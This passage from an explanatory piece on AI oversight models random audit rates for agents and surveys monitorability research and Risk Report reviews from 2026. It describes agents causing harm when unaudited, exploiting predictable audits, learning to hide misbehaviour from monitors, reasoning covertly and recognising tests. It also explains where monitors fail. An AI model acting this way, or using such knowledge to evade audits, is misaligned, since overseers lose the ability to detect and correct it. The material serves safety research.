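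(1 − q) × g − q × L

This is zero or less when

q ≥ g / (g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 1/10. Auditing exactly 10 percent of runs leaves the agent indifferent, so the builder should audit slightly more. Raising the penalty to 99 would lower the threshold to 1 percent. If the penalty stays at 9 but auditors recognise harm only 80 percent of the time, the required share rises to 12.5 percent.

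The audit rate, unlike the map, works better when the agent knows it. If the builder hasn't committed to a rate and the agent starts to behave, the audits find nothing, the builder stops auditing, and the agent again gains from causing harm. In the standard solution to the game without commitment, the agent causes harm just often enough to make auditing worthwhile. If an audit costs 1 and catching a harmful run saves 50, the agent causes harm in one run in 50. A builder can do better by committing to a rate above the threshold and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing.

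The agent must not be able to predict which runs the auditor will examine. If it can recognise an audit in progress, it faces no risk in the other runs. The auditor should therefore choose from the stored records after the runs have finished, so that no audit is in progress while the agent is acting.

The 10 percent figure depends on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- **The agent responds to penalties.** A developer can withdraw or retrain an agent that an auditor catches, but it is unclear whether a given agent attaches any weight to that. Accidents don't respond to penalties either.
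- **The harm is reversible.** An auditor finds harm after it has happened. If the agent isn't deterred, nine out of ten harmful runs go unseen at this rate, which might be tolerable for scorched towels but not for house fires.
- **The builder knows the stakes.** If the agent's gain is 9 instead of 1, the threshold is 50 percent.

A developer can make the penalty effective by deducting it from the agent's score in training. The formula then holds even if the agent never reasons about audits, because training responds to the average. But this carries the same risk as training on a monitor's alarms. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its misbehaviour. The developer therefore needs a second group of auditors whose findings are not used in training.

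### Where oversight stood in late 2026

Random audits and informed testers depend on somebody still being able to work out what an agent did. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In its May report, AISI had found that existing techniques largely worked well for current systems, though it expected their foundations to erode. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

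Much of the worry concerns monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's researchers expect these monitors to catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

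A monitor that checks a burner switch and a clock works just as well when the agent stops writing down its thoughts, which is an advantage of using predicates about the world. But the experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with safeguards such as blocking suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm.

Anthropic's answer is to build monitors that inspect the model's internal activity directly. Lindsey reports that tools for translating this activity into text already underlie monitors the company runs in production, but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They give builders a new kind of predicate, such as "the agent is treating this as a test". This could help to distinguish a plan from an accident when the abstract traces are identical, but it would not detect a towel that the agent hasn't noticed.

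The case that the strongest models are safe currently relies heavily on the limits of their abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of testing more common, than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring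 was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

An argument that relies on an agent's limited capabilities has to be made again for every new model, because a more skilled model can do things that the earlier worst case left out. The margin may already be shrinking for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after an assessment with much greater access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A builder who relies on an agent's lack of some skill, such as keeping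 track of time, should name the skill and test each new version for it before relying on the old miss rate.
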